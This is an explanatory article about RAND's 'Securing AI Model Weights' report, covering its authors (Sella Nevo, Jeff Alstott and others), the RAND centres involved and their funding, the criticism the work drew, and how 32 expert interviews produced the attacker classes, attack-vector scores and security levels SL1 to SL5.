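# Sella Nevo, RAND's AI security research and the team behind "Securing AI Model Weights"

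## Sella Nevo, Jeff Alstott and the RAND centres that study AI security

Sella Nevo directs the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), one of several research centres inside RAND, an American nonprofit that studies public policy. He is the lead author of *Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 report on how to protect advanced AI models from theft (RAND, 2024). Jeff Alstott, one of his five co-authors, headed a separate RAND centre at the time. That centre and Nevo's merged in October 2025 to form CAST.

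### Model weights and the motive for stealing them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A developer feeds the model enormous amounts of data, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model's outputs improve. *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), the RAND newsletter that announced the report, defines weights as the numeric variables that represent everything a model has learned. Nevo and his co-authors deal with the weights of frontier models, meaning models that, when developed, match or exceed the most capable ones in existence.

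A good set of weights is expensive to produce but cheap to use. "Securing AI Model Weights" cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, and about four of them make three words). At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These are 2024 prices, but the gap between training and running costs makes the weights worth stealing. A thief with a copy skips the data collection, training and research, and needs only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and enough hardware to run it. A competent thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

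The thief also avoids most of the developer's safeguards. A company that offers a model over the internet can log requests, block dangerous ones and close accounts, but it can't do any of this once someone else is running a copy. The stolen model may still refuse some requests because the developer trained it to, but whoever holds the weights can retrain it.

A rival might want a model's training data or architecture as much as its weights, but the focus on weights is partly practical. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes and few people need to read the whole file, so a large unauthorised copy is comparatively easy to notice or block. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise. Weights are still hard to protect, because customers expect the model to be online all the time and a company cannot simply keep it offline. Nevo and his co-authors counted at least one case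 by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and they cited press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024.

"Securing AI Model Weights" excludes models that developers choose to publish, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. It also takes no position on which models deserve protection, a question it describes as a subject of lively debate.

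### Attack vectors, attackers and security levels

The report lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Each vector is a distinct way an attacker could get closer to the weights. Many are familiar, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated, cracking passwords or tricking an employee. Others come from espionage and war, including placing an agent as a job candidate, breaking in with weapons, or seizing the site with an army. Some sophisticated tools are inexpensive, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

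Whether an attack vector is a realistic threat depends on the attacker, so *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each class has an approximate ceiling in people, time and money, and includes the abilities of the classes below it. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the classes one for one. The table condenses the 2024 definitions, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study of how to protect AI techniques.

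| Class and type of operation | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or insiders with fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have access instead | SL3 |
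| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5 |

The OC3 row puts a ten-person criminal gang beside a disgruntled employee. They have little in common as attackers, but Nevo and his co-authors grouped them because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. A system at SL3 needs the measures for both. The two state classes, OC4 and OC5, differ in frequency as well as size. The most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the handful they rank highest.

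A security level is the protection that a system needs if it is likely to stop most operations of the matching class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL1 consists largely of ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and access logs. At SL2, the weights are stored only on servers, never on laptops, and outside specialists review the security. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and a restricted software interface that lets authorised staff use the weights but makes them hard to copy. SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave the machine. At one megabit per second, one terabyte takes about three months to transfer, and somebody may notice in that time.

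SL5 was not yet possible in 2024. In its summary, RAND (2024) stated that nobody could protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and that the missing measures might take around five years to develop and deploy. It therefore advised starting early on projects such as isolated networks and special hardware for holding weights. It also listed more urgent steps, most of them achievable within about a year, such as gathering all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access.

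Nevo and his co-authors present the levels as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, not as a certification scheme, and the classes of attacker as rough thresholds along a continuum. A 30-person operation with $4 million, for example, falls between two rows of the table, so a company that fears one has to use its own judgement.

### Nevo: from flood forecasts to information security

Nevo worked in applied machine learning before he moved to AI security. According to his edX instructor profile, *Sella Nevo*, he led the Karmel group at Google Research, which developed Google's Flood Forecasting Initiative, a project that issues flood forecasts and warnings around the world. The group also worked on other humanitarian and environmental problems. He taught applied ethics and information security at Tel Aviv University and co-founded a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact.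 The profile also lists a role at a venture-capital firm that invests in climate start-ups and a seat on the advisory board of ALLFED, a charity that plans how to feed people after global disasters.

At RAND he directed the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats and emerging technologies, and then became founding director of CAST. In the introduction to *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*, a July 2026 interview with Nevo, RAND calls him an expert in information security and credits his work on weights with setting a standard that many frontier AI companies now use. The interview doesn't name the companies, so the credit is best taken as RAND's own assessment. The two biographical sketches mention no security experience before RAND other than his teaching, which is one reason the 32 expert interviews behind *Securing AI Model Weights* matter so much to its authority.

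Nevo says CAST's job is to bring together the technology, national security and policy communities. Asked in July 2026 what worried him most over the coming year, he named cyberattacks as the most imminent risk, though perhaps not the worst. He expected wide access to AI models that can carry out a whole intrusion without a skilled human, and he thought attackers would benefit before defenders caught up. He traces his motives to age 13, when he volunteered in a programme for lonely Holocaust survivors, and says he has tried ever since to ask what he could do on a given day that mattered.

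### Alstott: intelligence, the White House and TASP

Alstott has spent most of his career in government. The fullest dated account of it is SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a biography dated 26 April 2025 on the website of an AI conference in Singapore. He took a doctorate at Cambridge on complex networks and published on subjects including animal behaviour and technology forecasting. He then managed research programmes, including ones on AI and biosecurity, at IARPA, the agency that funds advanced research for the US intelligence community. He also belonged to an award-winning team on technology counterintelligence, which tries to stop foreign services from acquiring a country's technology, a problem close to that of stolen weights.

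Alstott worked at the White House as director for technology on the National Security Council and as an assistant director in the Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he dealt with technological competition and its risks. At RAND he became founding director of the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP), a senior information scientist and a professor of policy analysis. While at RAND, he also ran a programme on technology forecasting and the returns from research spending at the National Science Foundation, the US agency for basic research.

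He held that position in April 2025, before the merger. RAND's *Staff* page lists eight CAST leaders, and Alstott is not among them. The page covers only the leadership, so he may still work at RAND or for CAST in another role.

### Two centres become one

*Securing AI Model Weights* came out of the Meselson Center, Nevo's centre, not TASP, which Alstott headed when he co-authored the report. Both centres belonged to the same RAND division, Global and Emerging Risks, and their subjects overlapped. In the newsletter that announced the merger, RAND described TASP as studying how technologies like AI and biotechnology change global competition and threats, and the Meselson Center as concentrating on reducing the risks. In a later job advertisement, *Associate Director of Operations, CAST*, RAND described the split more simply, saying that TASP did AI policy while the Meselson Center did AI security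 and biosecurity.

The merger took effect on 1 October 2025. Alstott's institutional connection to CAST is therefore through TASP, one of its two predecessors, while Nevo is CAST's founding director. According to the advertisement, CAST has about 75 full-time employees, less than three years after the two original centres started.

CAST's range is much wider than the protection of weights. RAND lists eight research areas on the centre's home page:

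- AI security, which covers both the protection of frontier systems and what AI can do in cyberattack and defence
- technology policy and governance
- compute, meaning the processing power that AI needs and its use as an instrument of policy
- AI and energy
- the overlap of AI and biotechnology
- resilience to biological catastrophes
- mirror biology, the study of a possible form of life built from mirror-image molecules that might endanger humans, animals and plants
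- "AI analysts", an attempt to automate the centre's own research

The work on AI and biotechnology includes Canary, a joint initiative with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Erich Devendorf heads AI security at CAST, and Bill Zito heads AI policy and is associate director. The centre is still part of the Global and Emerging Risks division, which Matan Chorev, a foreign policy specialist, has led since 12 March 2026 (RAND, 2026). The division also has a separate Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, with its own director.

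### Who pays

Donors pay for much of this research. For the weight-security report, RAND acknowledged only "gifts from RAND supporters", without naming them. A year later, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a Meselson Center study of how government and industry could enforce AI security, disclosed gifts from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with a long-standing interest in risks from AI. The grantmaker renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, and RAND lists it under that name among the division's supporters, along with the foundation Good Ventures and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

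Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* lists a $5.5 million gift to RAND in 2023, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists a further $10.5 million in October of that year. TASP received $6 million in August 2024, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* (2024). Open Philanthropy also recommended $14 million for RAND's biosecurity work, though the grant description does not name the Meselson Center. The four gifts total $36 million.

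RAND says donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations, and both Mitch and colleagues' study and CAST's 2026 report on AI techniques include that statement. The form of Open Philanthropy's four gifts gives it some support, because each left Jason Matheny, RAND's president, to decide where the money went. But this is a weaker safeguard than it might be, because Matheny co-wrote the 2023 interim report on weight security. The final report's acknowledgements also list Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, among a dozen or so people who helped with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking. None of this is evidence that a funder altered a conclusion. It does suggest that funder and researchers agreed on which questions were worth asking, and RAND's statement does not cover the choice of questions.

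Political criticism of this network began in Washington in autumn 2023. That October, Lazzaro (2023) relayed in Fortune's AI newsletter Politico's finding that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. On 13 September 2024 Ted Cruz, the ranking Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, criticised RAND by name in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He accused RAND of playing an outsized role in drafting President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and of having close ties to AI companies that stood to benefit from it. He added that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made in Senate testimony the month before it was issued. That official was Alstott, who testified as TASP's director. Cruz also reported that a RAND spokesperson had described its contribution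 as initial recommendations for some provisions, but he dismissed this as an attempt to minimise RAND's role.

Cruz's figure of $16 million for Open Philanthropy's giving to RAND in 2023 matches the grant records. Open Philanthropy was a separate organisation that got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, so Cruz was wrong to call it the AI companies' "charitable arm". His letter was about the executive order and RAND's research on online misinformation, and he did not object in it to the work on securing weights.

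## Who wrote the weight-security report and how the team came together

Six people wrote the final version of *Securing AI Model Weights*. An interim version came out in 2023 with five authors, including Jason Matheny, RAND's president and chief executive. The final report, which RAND released on 30 May 2024, no longer listed Matheny and added Yogev Bar-On and Henry Alexander Bradley. Five of the six final authors worked at RAND, and the sixth, Dan Lahav, worked at Pattern Labs, a private security company.

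### From five authors to six

In an August 2024 podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo said the work took more than a year, so it must have begun by about spring 2023, several months before the interim report. He praised his co-authors, most of them at RAND, and called the project a collaboration with Pattern Labs.

When the host asked how he researched and wrote the report, he talked mostly about sources. The team "didn't have remotely all of the information" it needed, so it consulted about 30 experts and reviewed several hundred written sources. He didn't say how the authors met or who approached whom, and the note on affiliations in RAND's final report doesn't cover this either.

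| | Interim report | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Released | October 2023 | 30 May 2024, revised June 2024 |
| Authors, in order | Nevo, Lahav, Karpur, Alstott, Matheny | Nevo, Lahav, Karpur, Bar-On, Bradley, Alstott |
| RAND series | Working paper | Research report |
| Attack vectors | About 40 | 38 |

Lahav is second in both lists, so Pattern Labs was involved by the interim stage at the latest. RAND doesn't explain the order of the names, so Alstott's move from fourth place to last isn't good evidence of a supervising role, although in some sciences the senior researcher who supervised the work is listed last. The affiliation note and acknowledgements don't specify which of the six did what. Apart from RAND's description of Nevo as lead author in its newsletter, there is no good basis for crediting a particular chapter or recommendation to one person.

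Matheny reappears in the final report's acknowledgements. RAND doesn't explain the change, but its effect was probably good, since one of the report's two peer reviewers worked for Matheny.

### Lahav, Karpur, Bar-On and Bradley

Lahav has the clearest public role of the four. He joined Nevo in speaking to the press about both versions of the report. VentureBeat, which covered the interim version, called him an AI researcher, while SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, on the final version, identified him as co-founder and chief executive of Pattern Labs. He told VentureBeat that some of the attack vectors were "information security classics" and that others might be unique to AI weight theft. His remark does not show which of them he worked on.

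Pattern Labs has since renamed itself Irregular, and Lahav is still its chief executive. The report's affiliation note uses the old name, but the company's page about the report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, credits "Irregular CEO Dan Lahav with RAND" and doesn't mention Pattern Labs.

Ajay Karpur was at RAND when the final report came out. He is third author of both versions, and only Nevo, Lahav and Alstott are also credited on both. Bar-On and Bradley, also at RAND in 2024, are credited only on the final version. They became authors in the seven months between the two versions but may have helped earlier without credit.

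RAND's affiliation note doesn't give job titles or fields of training, and it dates from 2024, so Karpur and Bar-On may now work elsewhere. Bradley was still writing for RAND two years after the weight-security report, when he and Nevo co-wrote the July 2026 study of AI techniques with Brass-Gershovich and three others.

### What changed between the two versions

*Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence*, a June 2024 trade-press article in Fierce Network, dates the interim report to October 2023. Much of what is known about the interim report's wording comes from passages VentureBeat quoted.

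The argument for guarding weights barely changed between the interim and final reports. In the interim text, weights "uniquely represent the result of many different costly and challenging prerequisites" for training a model. In the final text, they "uniquely represent the culmination" of those prerequisites. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a July 2024 paper on how the US government might handle AI emergencies, still quoted Nevo and his co-authors in the older wording, which matches VentureBeat's quotation. One of the paper's three scenarios was a foreign actor stealing a powerful model's weights.

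VentureBeat earlier reported "approximately 40" attack vectors in one place and 40 in another, while the final report lists 38. Nevo and his co-authors don't mention the earlier total when they describe how they compiled the final list. They may have merged or dropped some entries, or the first figure may have been a round number.

The five security levels probably date from the interim report. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (May 2024) describes a study with more than thirty interviews, about forty attack vectors and five levels. The figure of forty suggests that the paper drew on the interim report. If so, the team had done most of its interviews and settled the basic structure by October 2023.

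Some of the final report's evidence is too recent to have been in the interim version:

- The training costs of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra come from Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2024.
- The Mistral leak happened in January 2024.
- OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a set of commitments on dangerous capabilities, in December 2023.

The OpenAI document matters most to the argument. Anthropic had published a similar policy in September 2023, and both companies were now promising safety measures that would depend on how capable their models became. Nevo and his co-authors reasoned that such promises mean little unless outsiders can tell what a given security measure would stop. They propose a shared set of levels mainly to help outsiders do this.

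In the podcast that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo played down both the Mistral leak and the earlier leak of Meta's Llama model, saying that neither was the kind of event the report was about. Meta had been giving Llama to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and planned to release it anyway. Mistral's chief executive said the company had shared its model freely with clients and that an employee of one of them put it online. Both leaks show that nobody can take back a leaked model, but they are weak evidence of how well a company could protect a model it was really trying to keep private.

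The two texts also differ in how firmly they describe the evidence for the attack vectors. VentureBeat quoted a sentence from the interim report saying there was empirical evidence that attackers were actively using them. The final report normally required a documented case, but it made exceptions if most of the experts who commented on an attack vector thought it "nascent but likely", as with several attacks specific to AI, or if several experts testified to real cases that weren't public. The interim text may have had similar exceptions elsewhere, but the final version is safer to cite because it shows that some entries rest on expert judgement.

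### Early objections

The interim report drew attention to a disagreement about whether companies should restrict access to weights at all. VentureBeat contrasted it with a Stanford policy brief in which Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and others argued that openly available weights help competition, innovation and transparency, and that there was still little evidence that they added risk compared with closed models or older technology. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, thought it was too late to worry about leaks because capable weights were already public and many people knew how to train more.

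Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said that secrecy is a poor form of security and that software gets safer when anyone can inspect it. This is a good argument about ordinary software, where inspection turns up bugs and users can install the fix, but it applies less well to a model that can do harm when it works exactly as designed. Heather Frase of Georgetown University added that faulty open-source software mostly hurt the people who had chosen to install it, whereas a misused model can hurt people who have never used it.

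Falcon's objection is strongest for the models of 2023, and Nevo largely agreed with him about those. Nevo told VentureBeat that current models didn't worry him, but he thought it plausible that within two years models would matter a great deal to national security. He didn't think the industry was on track to protect them. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, also said that the open models of the day were not the biggest risk, but he spent almost half his working time protecting the file that held the weights of Claude, Anthropic's model. RAND later thanked Clinton as one of the experts who contributed ideas to the final report.

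So the dispute was really about future models, and neither side had much evidence about them at the time. The final report covers only models that developers keep private and takes no position on the dispute.

### Peer review and the June revision

Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Michael Vermeer of RAND reviewed the final report. Nevo and his co-authors thank both for their "comments and critique" but don't describe the criticisms or any changes made in response.

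One colleague and one outsider formally reviewed the report, which is reasonable but limits outside scrutiny. Vermeer also reviewed the 2026 study of AI techniques, this time with Michael Sulmeyer, according to its acknowledgements. Vermeer presumably knows the framework well by now, which makes him good at catching inconsistencies but perhaps less likely to question its foundations.

RAND revised the report within weeks of publishing it. According to a notice in the June 2024 text, RAND added acknowledgements, corrected formatting and made an addition to Appendix A, which contains the full list of attack vectors with real-world examples. RAND didn't specify what it added to the appendix, so the June text is the safer one to cite for the list. The first edition, available on 30 May, lacked at least some of the names now in the acknowledgements, possibly including Matheny and Holden Karnofsky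 of Open Philanthropy, who both helped with the report.

### The company's commercial interest

Pattern Labs was a sensible partner for this work. Nevo had come to RAND from applied machine learning and Alstott from government research management, and a report full of practical advice for security teams needed someone who did security work for a living. But the company's involvement is also a problem, because it sells services in the field that the report helped define. RAND wrote the report for security teams at frontier AI companies and the policymakers who deal with them, and those security teams are the obvious customers for a firm like Lahav's.

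Irregular has made use of the connection with a page on its website that presents the report as a framework that can help AI companies plan their security. There's nothing improper in this, but it shows that the company values the report's standing.

It is harder to show that this interest affected the report's contents. The most direct overlap is the advice that AI companies should have outside specialists review their security, which benefits firms that offer such reviews. But that advice was standard in the security industry long before 2024, and a team with no commercial ties would almost certainly have given it too. The authors also declined to turn the levels into a certification scheme, which would have created steady business for the certifiers.

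Any slant would be harder to detect in the claims about the most capable attackers. Nevo said on Rodriguez and Harris's podcast that researchers see tens of thousands of amateur and opportunistic attacks a year and understand them well, but that there is "huge uncertainty" about state operations. A company that sells protection has some reason to rate state attackers' abilities highly, but researchers whose centre exists to reduce catastrophic risks might too. Removing Lahav from the author list would not have improved the public evidence.

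RAND's safeguards address part of the problem. Its research integrity statement in the report lists staff training, project screening, mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest and publication of funding sources. Fierce Network reported that the US Department of Defense had commissioned the report, but RAND's funding statement mentions only gifts from its supporters. RAND is a much better authority on who paid it, so Fierce Network was probably wrong.

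The disclosure about Pattern Labs is less detailed. The affiliation note lists Lahav and his company but doesn't say what the company does or who its clients were. This matters because 14 of the 32 experts interviewed were senior staff at frontier AI companies. If Pattern Labs was already working for any of those companies, it was helping to collect opinions from its own clients' staff. If it wasn't, RAND could have said so in a sentence. Peer review can't replace this disclosure, because reviewers can check whether a recommendation follows from the evidence but can't be expected to know a private company's clients.

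## The 32 expert interviews and how they became scores and security levels

Interviews with 32 experts are a primary source for *Securing AI Model Weights*, particularly for its security levels and recommendations. RAND divides the experts into six groups:

- 8 senior information security staff at frontier AI companies
- 6 other senior staff at frontier AI companies
- 6 government national security staff who specialise in information security
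- 6 prominent experts from the information security industry
- 4 independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier AI organisations
- 2 specialists in insider threats

These add up to 32, so the figure of 31 in the report's concluding chapter is probably a mistake. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the national security experts came from several countries, and that the team spoke to people who work on attack as well as defence.

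RAND thanks 18 experts by name, including Jason Clinton of Anthropic; Phil Venables, then head of information security at Google Cloud; Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director; Anne Neuberger, then a White House cybersecurity official; and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Others preferred to stay unnamed. If all 18 named experts were interviewed, 14 of the 32 interviewees are anonymous. RAND doesn't match names to groups in the acknowledgements, and it warns that not every expert supports every conclusion, so being named isn't evidence that someone agrees with, for example, the requirements for SL5.

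Fourteen of the 32 experts worked at the companies the report's recommendations are for, and another four used to, so more than half were current or former employees. They were an obvious choice because they know how companies store weights and how much of a burden a new restriction would be. They also had a stake in the answers. A head of security might welcome a report that justifies a bigger budget, while a research manager might want fewer restrictions. RAND doesn't break down the scores by group, so nobody outside the team can check whether company staff answered differently from the rest. Only six interviewees came from government, the group most likely to have seen state operations from the inside, although some of the industry experts may have worked in government earlier.

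### The interview questions

Appendix D of the report lists the questions for the first round of interviews. The interviewer described the project's goals and asked for reactions to the goals and scope. The next questions covered attack vectors, public examples of real attacks, and the defences that AI companies should put first. One question was what the expert would most advocate after weighing the security benefit against the costs, including lost productivity. The interviewer also asked for reading suggestions and whether the expert would review drafts.

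The first interviews followed what Nevo and his co-authors call an informal protocol. They varied the wording, followed up on answers and sometimes skipped questions, depending on what each expert knew. That suits a group ranging from AI researchers to specialists in insider threats, but it means the interviews can't be treated as a survey. If only a few experts mentioned a problem, the others may have disagreed, or the interviewer may not have raised it with them.

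The questions also leaned slightly towards adding threats. Interviewers asked which attack vectors AI companies underrate, but had no matching question about overrated ones. Experts could still mention those when asked about controversial suggestions, and they could argue for lower scores in later rounds.

The protocol also included the question "Who else should we talk to in order to inform the report?" Referrals are a practical way to find experts in a field where much of the knowledge is secret, but they can narrow a sample because people tend to recommend colleagues they know and respect. RAND doesn't state how many of the 32 came through referrals, so it is hard to tell how much this affected the sample.

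### From suggestions to scores

The team first drew up five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5, in consultation with experts. It then compiled possible attack vectors from the literature and the interviews. Each vector normally needed a documented real-world case, but expert judgement or testimony about secret cases could take its place. Expert judgement meant the view of a majority of the experts who commented on that vector, and there could be only a few of them. Where the team had no direct public example, it offered a similar one.

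The team then developed feasibility scores, from 1 to 5, for each vector and each class of attacker. Experts first gave their own estimates. The team turned these into a draft table and asked experts what they would change. Finally, it held in-person workshops where experts could discuss the scores and suggest further corrections.

Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the team encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. This was a reasonable use of their time, but an unchallenged score could mean either that everyone agreed with it or that few people knew enough to object. People also tend to stay close to a number they have already seen. The finished table has 190 scores (38 vectors for five classes of attacker) but doesn't give the number of experts behind each one or the range of their answers.

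Some experts gave ranges or comments in words, so the team based each score on what it calls a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, rounded to a whole number, rather than a true average. The team had to judge how much each comment should count.

The team disregarded a proposed score if existing evidence directly contradicted it. It gives the example of an expert who considers an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that has already carried it out several times. The rule is reasonable, but it probably pushes scores up, because a few known cases can refute a claim that an attack is infeasible, while claims that one is feasible can rarely be refuted by a lack of known cases, especially when the attackers work in secret.

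### What a score means

Each score stands for a range of probabilities. A 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, a 2 means 20–40%, a 3 means 40–60%, a 4 means 60–80% and a 5 means more than 80%. Nevo and his co-authors gave the experts detailed instructions about what they were estimating:

- The estimate is for one operation against one target.
- The target is an average technology company with SL1 protection. If a vector is a way of defeating a particular defence, the target is assumed to have that defence.
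- An attack succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain.
- The attacker must be willing to go ahead, given the cost and risk, as well as able to.
- In a mixed class such as OC3, the score is for whichever member is best at that attack.

A 5 therefore means that a state would probably complete one useful step against an ordinary, lightly protected company, not that it has more than an 80% chance of stealing a frontier model. A low score may reflect either an attacker's lack of ability or its unwillingness to take the risk.

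Repeated attempts matter too. Suppose that five operations each have a 20% chance of success, the top of the range for a score of 1, and that their results are independent. The chance that all five fail is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 33%. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.67, or 67%

So an attack that scores 1 can still be likely to succeed eventually. How likely depends heavily on where in the range the true figure lies. At 2% per attempt, which would also score 1, five attempts would have only about a 10% chance of producing a success. Independence is also a strong assumption, because five attackers targeting the same company face the same defences. If those defences either stopped all five or let all five through, a 20% chance per attempt would still be a 20% chance overall.

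### From scores to security levels

The scores help determine where each defence belongs. Under the rule that Nevo and his co-authors describe, a measure against a particular attack vector goes into the lowest security level whose matching class of attacker scores above 1. The rule works like this for five of the vectors:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defences start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
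| Social engineering (manipulating people) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and exploiting individual unknown software flaws | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

Bribery and planted candidates both involve people inside the company, but their scores rise at different attacker classes. Bribery jumps to 4 at OC3, the class that includes criminal gangs, so a company that wants SL3 needs defences against it. Planting a candidate stays at 1 until OC4, so measures aimed at it can wait until SL4. The security levels broadly follow this pattern. SL3 includes an insider threat programme, and SL4 adds a more advanced one and occasional tests of employees' integrity. The SL3 programme would presumably catch some planted employees too.

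Applied to all 38 attack vectors, the rule adds 10 at SL1, 5 at SL2, 14 at SL3, 8 at SL4 and only military takeover at SL5. SL5 also has a long list of extra requirements, including a completely isolated network, strict limits on suppliers and eight independent layers of security, up from four at SL4. Few of these requirements have much to do with military takeover. They make more sense as stronger protection against vectors that already appear at lower levels and that the most capable attackers carry out more successfully.

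The rule can't determine how much stronger that protection should be. To decide this, the team consulted experts repeatedly and applied general principles, such as having a second defence in case the first fails. When experts gave conflicting advice, the team looked for what it considered reasonable compromises. Nevo and his co-authors describe the process as general engagement with feedback rather than a strict formula.

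Lower levels also have exceptions. Planting a portable device on the premises scores 2 even for amateurs, so defences against it should start at SL1. But routine sweeps for unauthorised devices first appear at SL3, although general office security at SL2 gives some protection. The scores are therefore a good guide to why a type of defence appears early or late, but they can't justify every item in the levels.

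### Eight attack vectors or about a dozen

Nevo and his co-authors write in the summary that "about a dozen" attack vectors are likely infeasible for nonstate actors but feasible for states. In two later chapters, they give the number as eight instead.

The scores support eight, with one qualification. Nine vectors score 1 for all of OC1, OC2 and OC3:

- intentional backdoors in access control systems
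- model extraction (reconstructing a model from its answers)
- side-channel attacks (which exploit physical by-products of computing, such as power use)
- evasion of physical access controls
- penetration of physical hardware security
- armed break-in
- military takeover
- planted job candidates
- pressure on the company through other organisations

Eight of the nine rise above 1 at OC4, while military takeover does so only at OC5. That probably explains why "Securing AI Model Weights" leaves military takeover out, since its concluding chapter describes the eight as critical when defending against OC4 and OC5. The chapter on attack vectors instead says "OC4 or OC5", and by that wording the count should be nine.

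The summary's figure of a dozen is harder to explain. The authors may have used a looser definition of "infeasible". For example, 11 vectors score 1 or 2 for OC3 and at least 4 for OC5, so the best nonstate attackers would probably fail and the best state attackers would probably succeed. The figure may also come from an earlier draft of the table. Eight is the better number to cite, because the authors explain how they define it and readers can check it against the scores. The discrepancy doesn't affect the security levels, since the rule for assigning defences uses individual scores.

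### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

Experts broadly agreed about ordinary digital attacks, such as exploiting software flaws and stealing login details. Their views varied much more on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual ways of reaching data or networks. "Securing AI Model Weights" singles out side-channel attacks and access to large stocks of unknown software flaws as two vectors that divided the experts. Most experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were. The report also marks all five AI-specific attacks, along with social engineering and password cracking, as attacks whose nature could change very rapidly.

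The same score can therefore hide very different amounts of agreement. Side-channel attacks and mistakes in a company's security configuration both score 3 for OC5, but the experts were divided on side-channel attacks and mostly agreed on the category that includes configuration mistakes. If half the experts thought an attack almost impossible and half thought it almost certain, a score of 3 would not match any expert's opinion.

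Opinions on the security levels followed a similar pattern. Experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They differed over the details of SL3, which some wanted set a little higher or lower. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about what would work at all, and the most controversial measures were those that would most harm productivity and company culture.

One dispute was about how many people should have access to the weights. Some experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell sharply, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Nevo argued for a cut in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris. He imagined a company that gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98% confident in each of them. If each employee's decision is independent, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is only about 36%. With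 15 employees, it rises to 74%, which still leaves a 26% chance of a leak. The 98% is invented, so the example is best read as an argument against relying on trust alone. To partly resolve the dispute, Nevo and his co-authors suggest letting staff use the weights through restricted interfaces that make copying difficult.

Experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave systems that hold the weights. Some thought such limits were very useful and had little effect on legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and seriously disruptive. In general, the experts agreed more easily on which measures belonged in a security level than on which ones gave the most protection.

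The experts overwhelmingly agreed on two priorities. One was modern, well-run security infrastructure, which other protections depend on. The other was confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is using it. They considered the technology feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production in mid-2024. They also broadly agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

### The two extremes on state attackers

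The experts disagreed most about how to stop the most capable states. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that some experts claimed standard industry practice was enough to stop even these attackers, while others claimed nothing physically possible would stop them. He thought the evidence clearly ruled out the first view. He also thought the second went slightly too far, because countries have in the past wanted particular information and failed to get it.

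In the written report, the optimists call for more security than in the view Nevo described. They hold that the SL3 measures would be sufficient against all attackers, and SL3 goes well beyond standard practice, with an insider threat programme, restricted interfaces and elite outside testers. Past break-ins at companies that followed standard practice are good evidence against the view Nevo described, but they don't settle whether SL3 would be enough. Nevo was speaking from memory on a podcast, so he may have been paraphrasing. Still, the report's version needs a separate answer, because if it is true, SL4 and SL5 are largely unnecessary.

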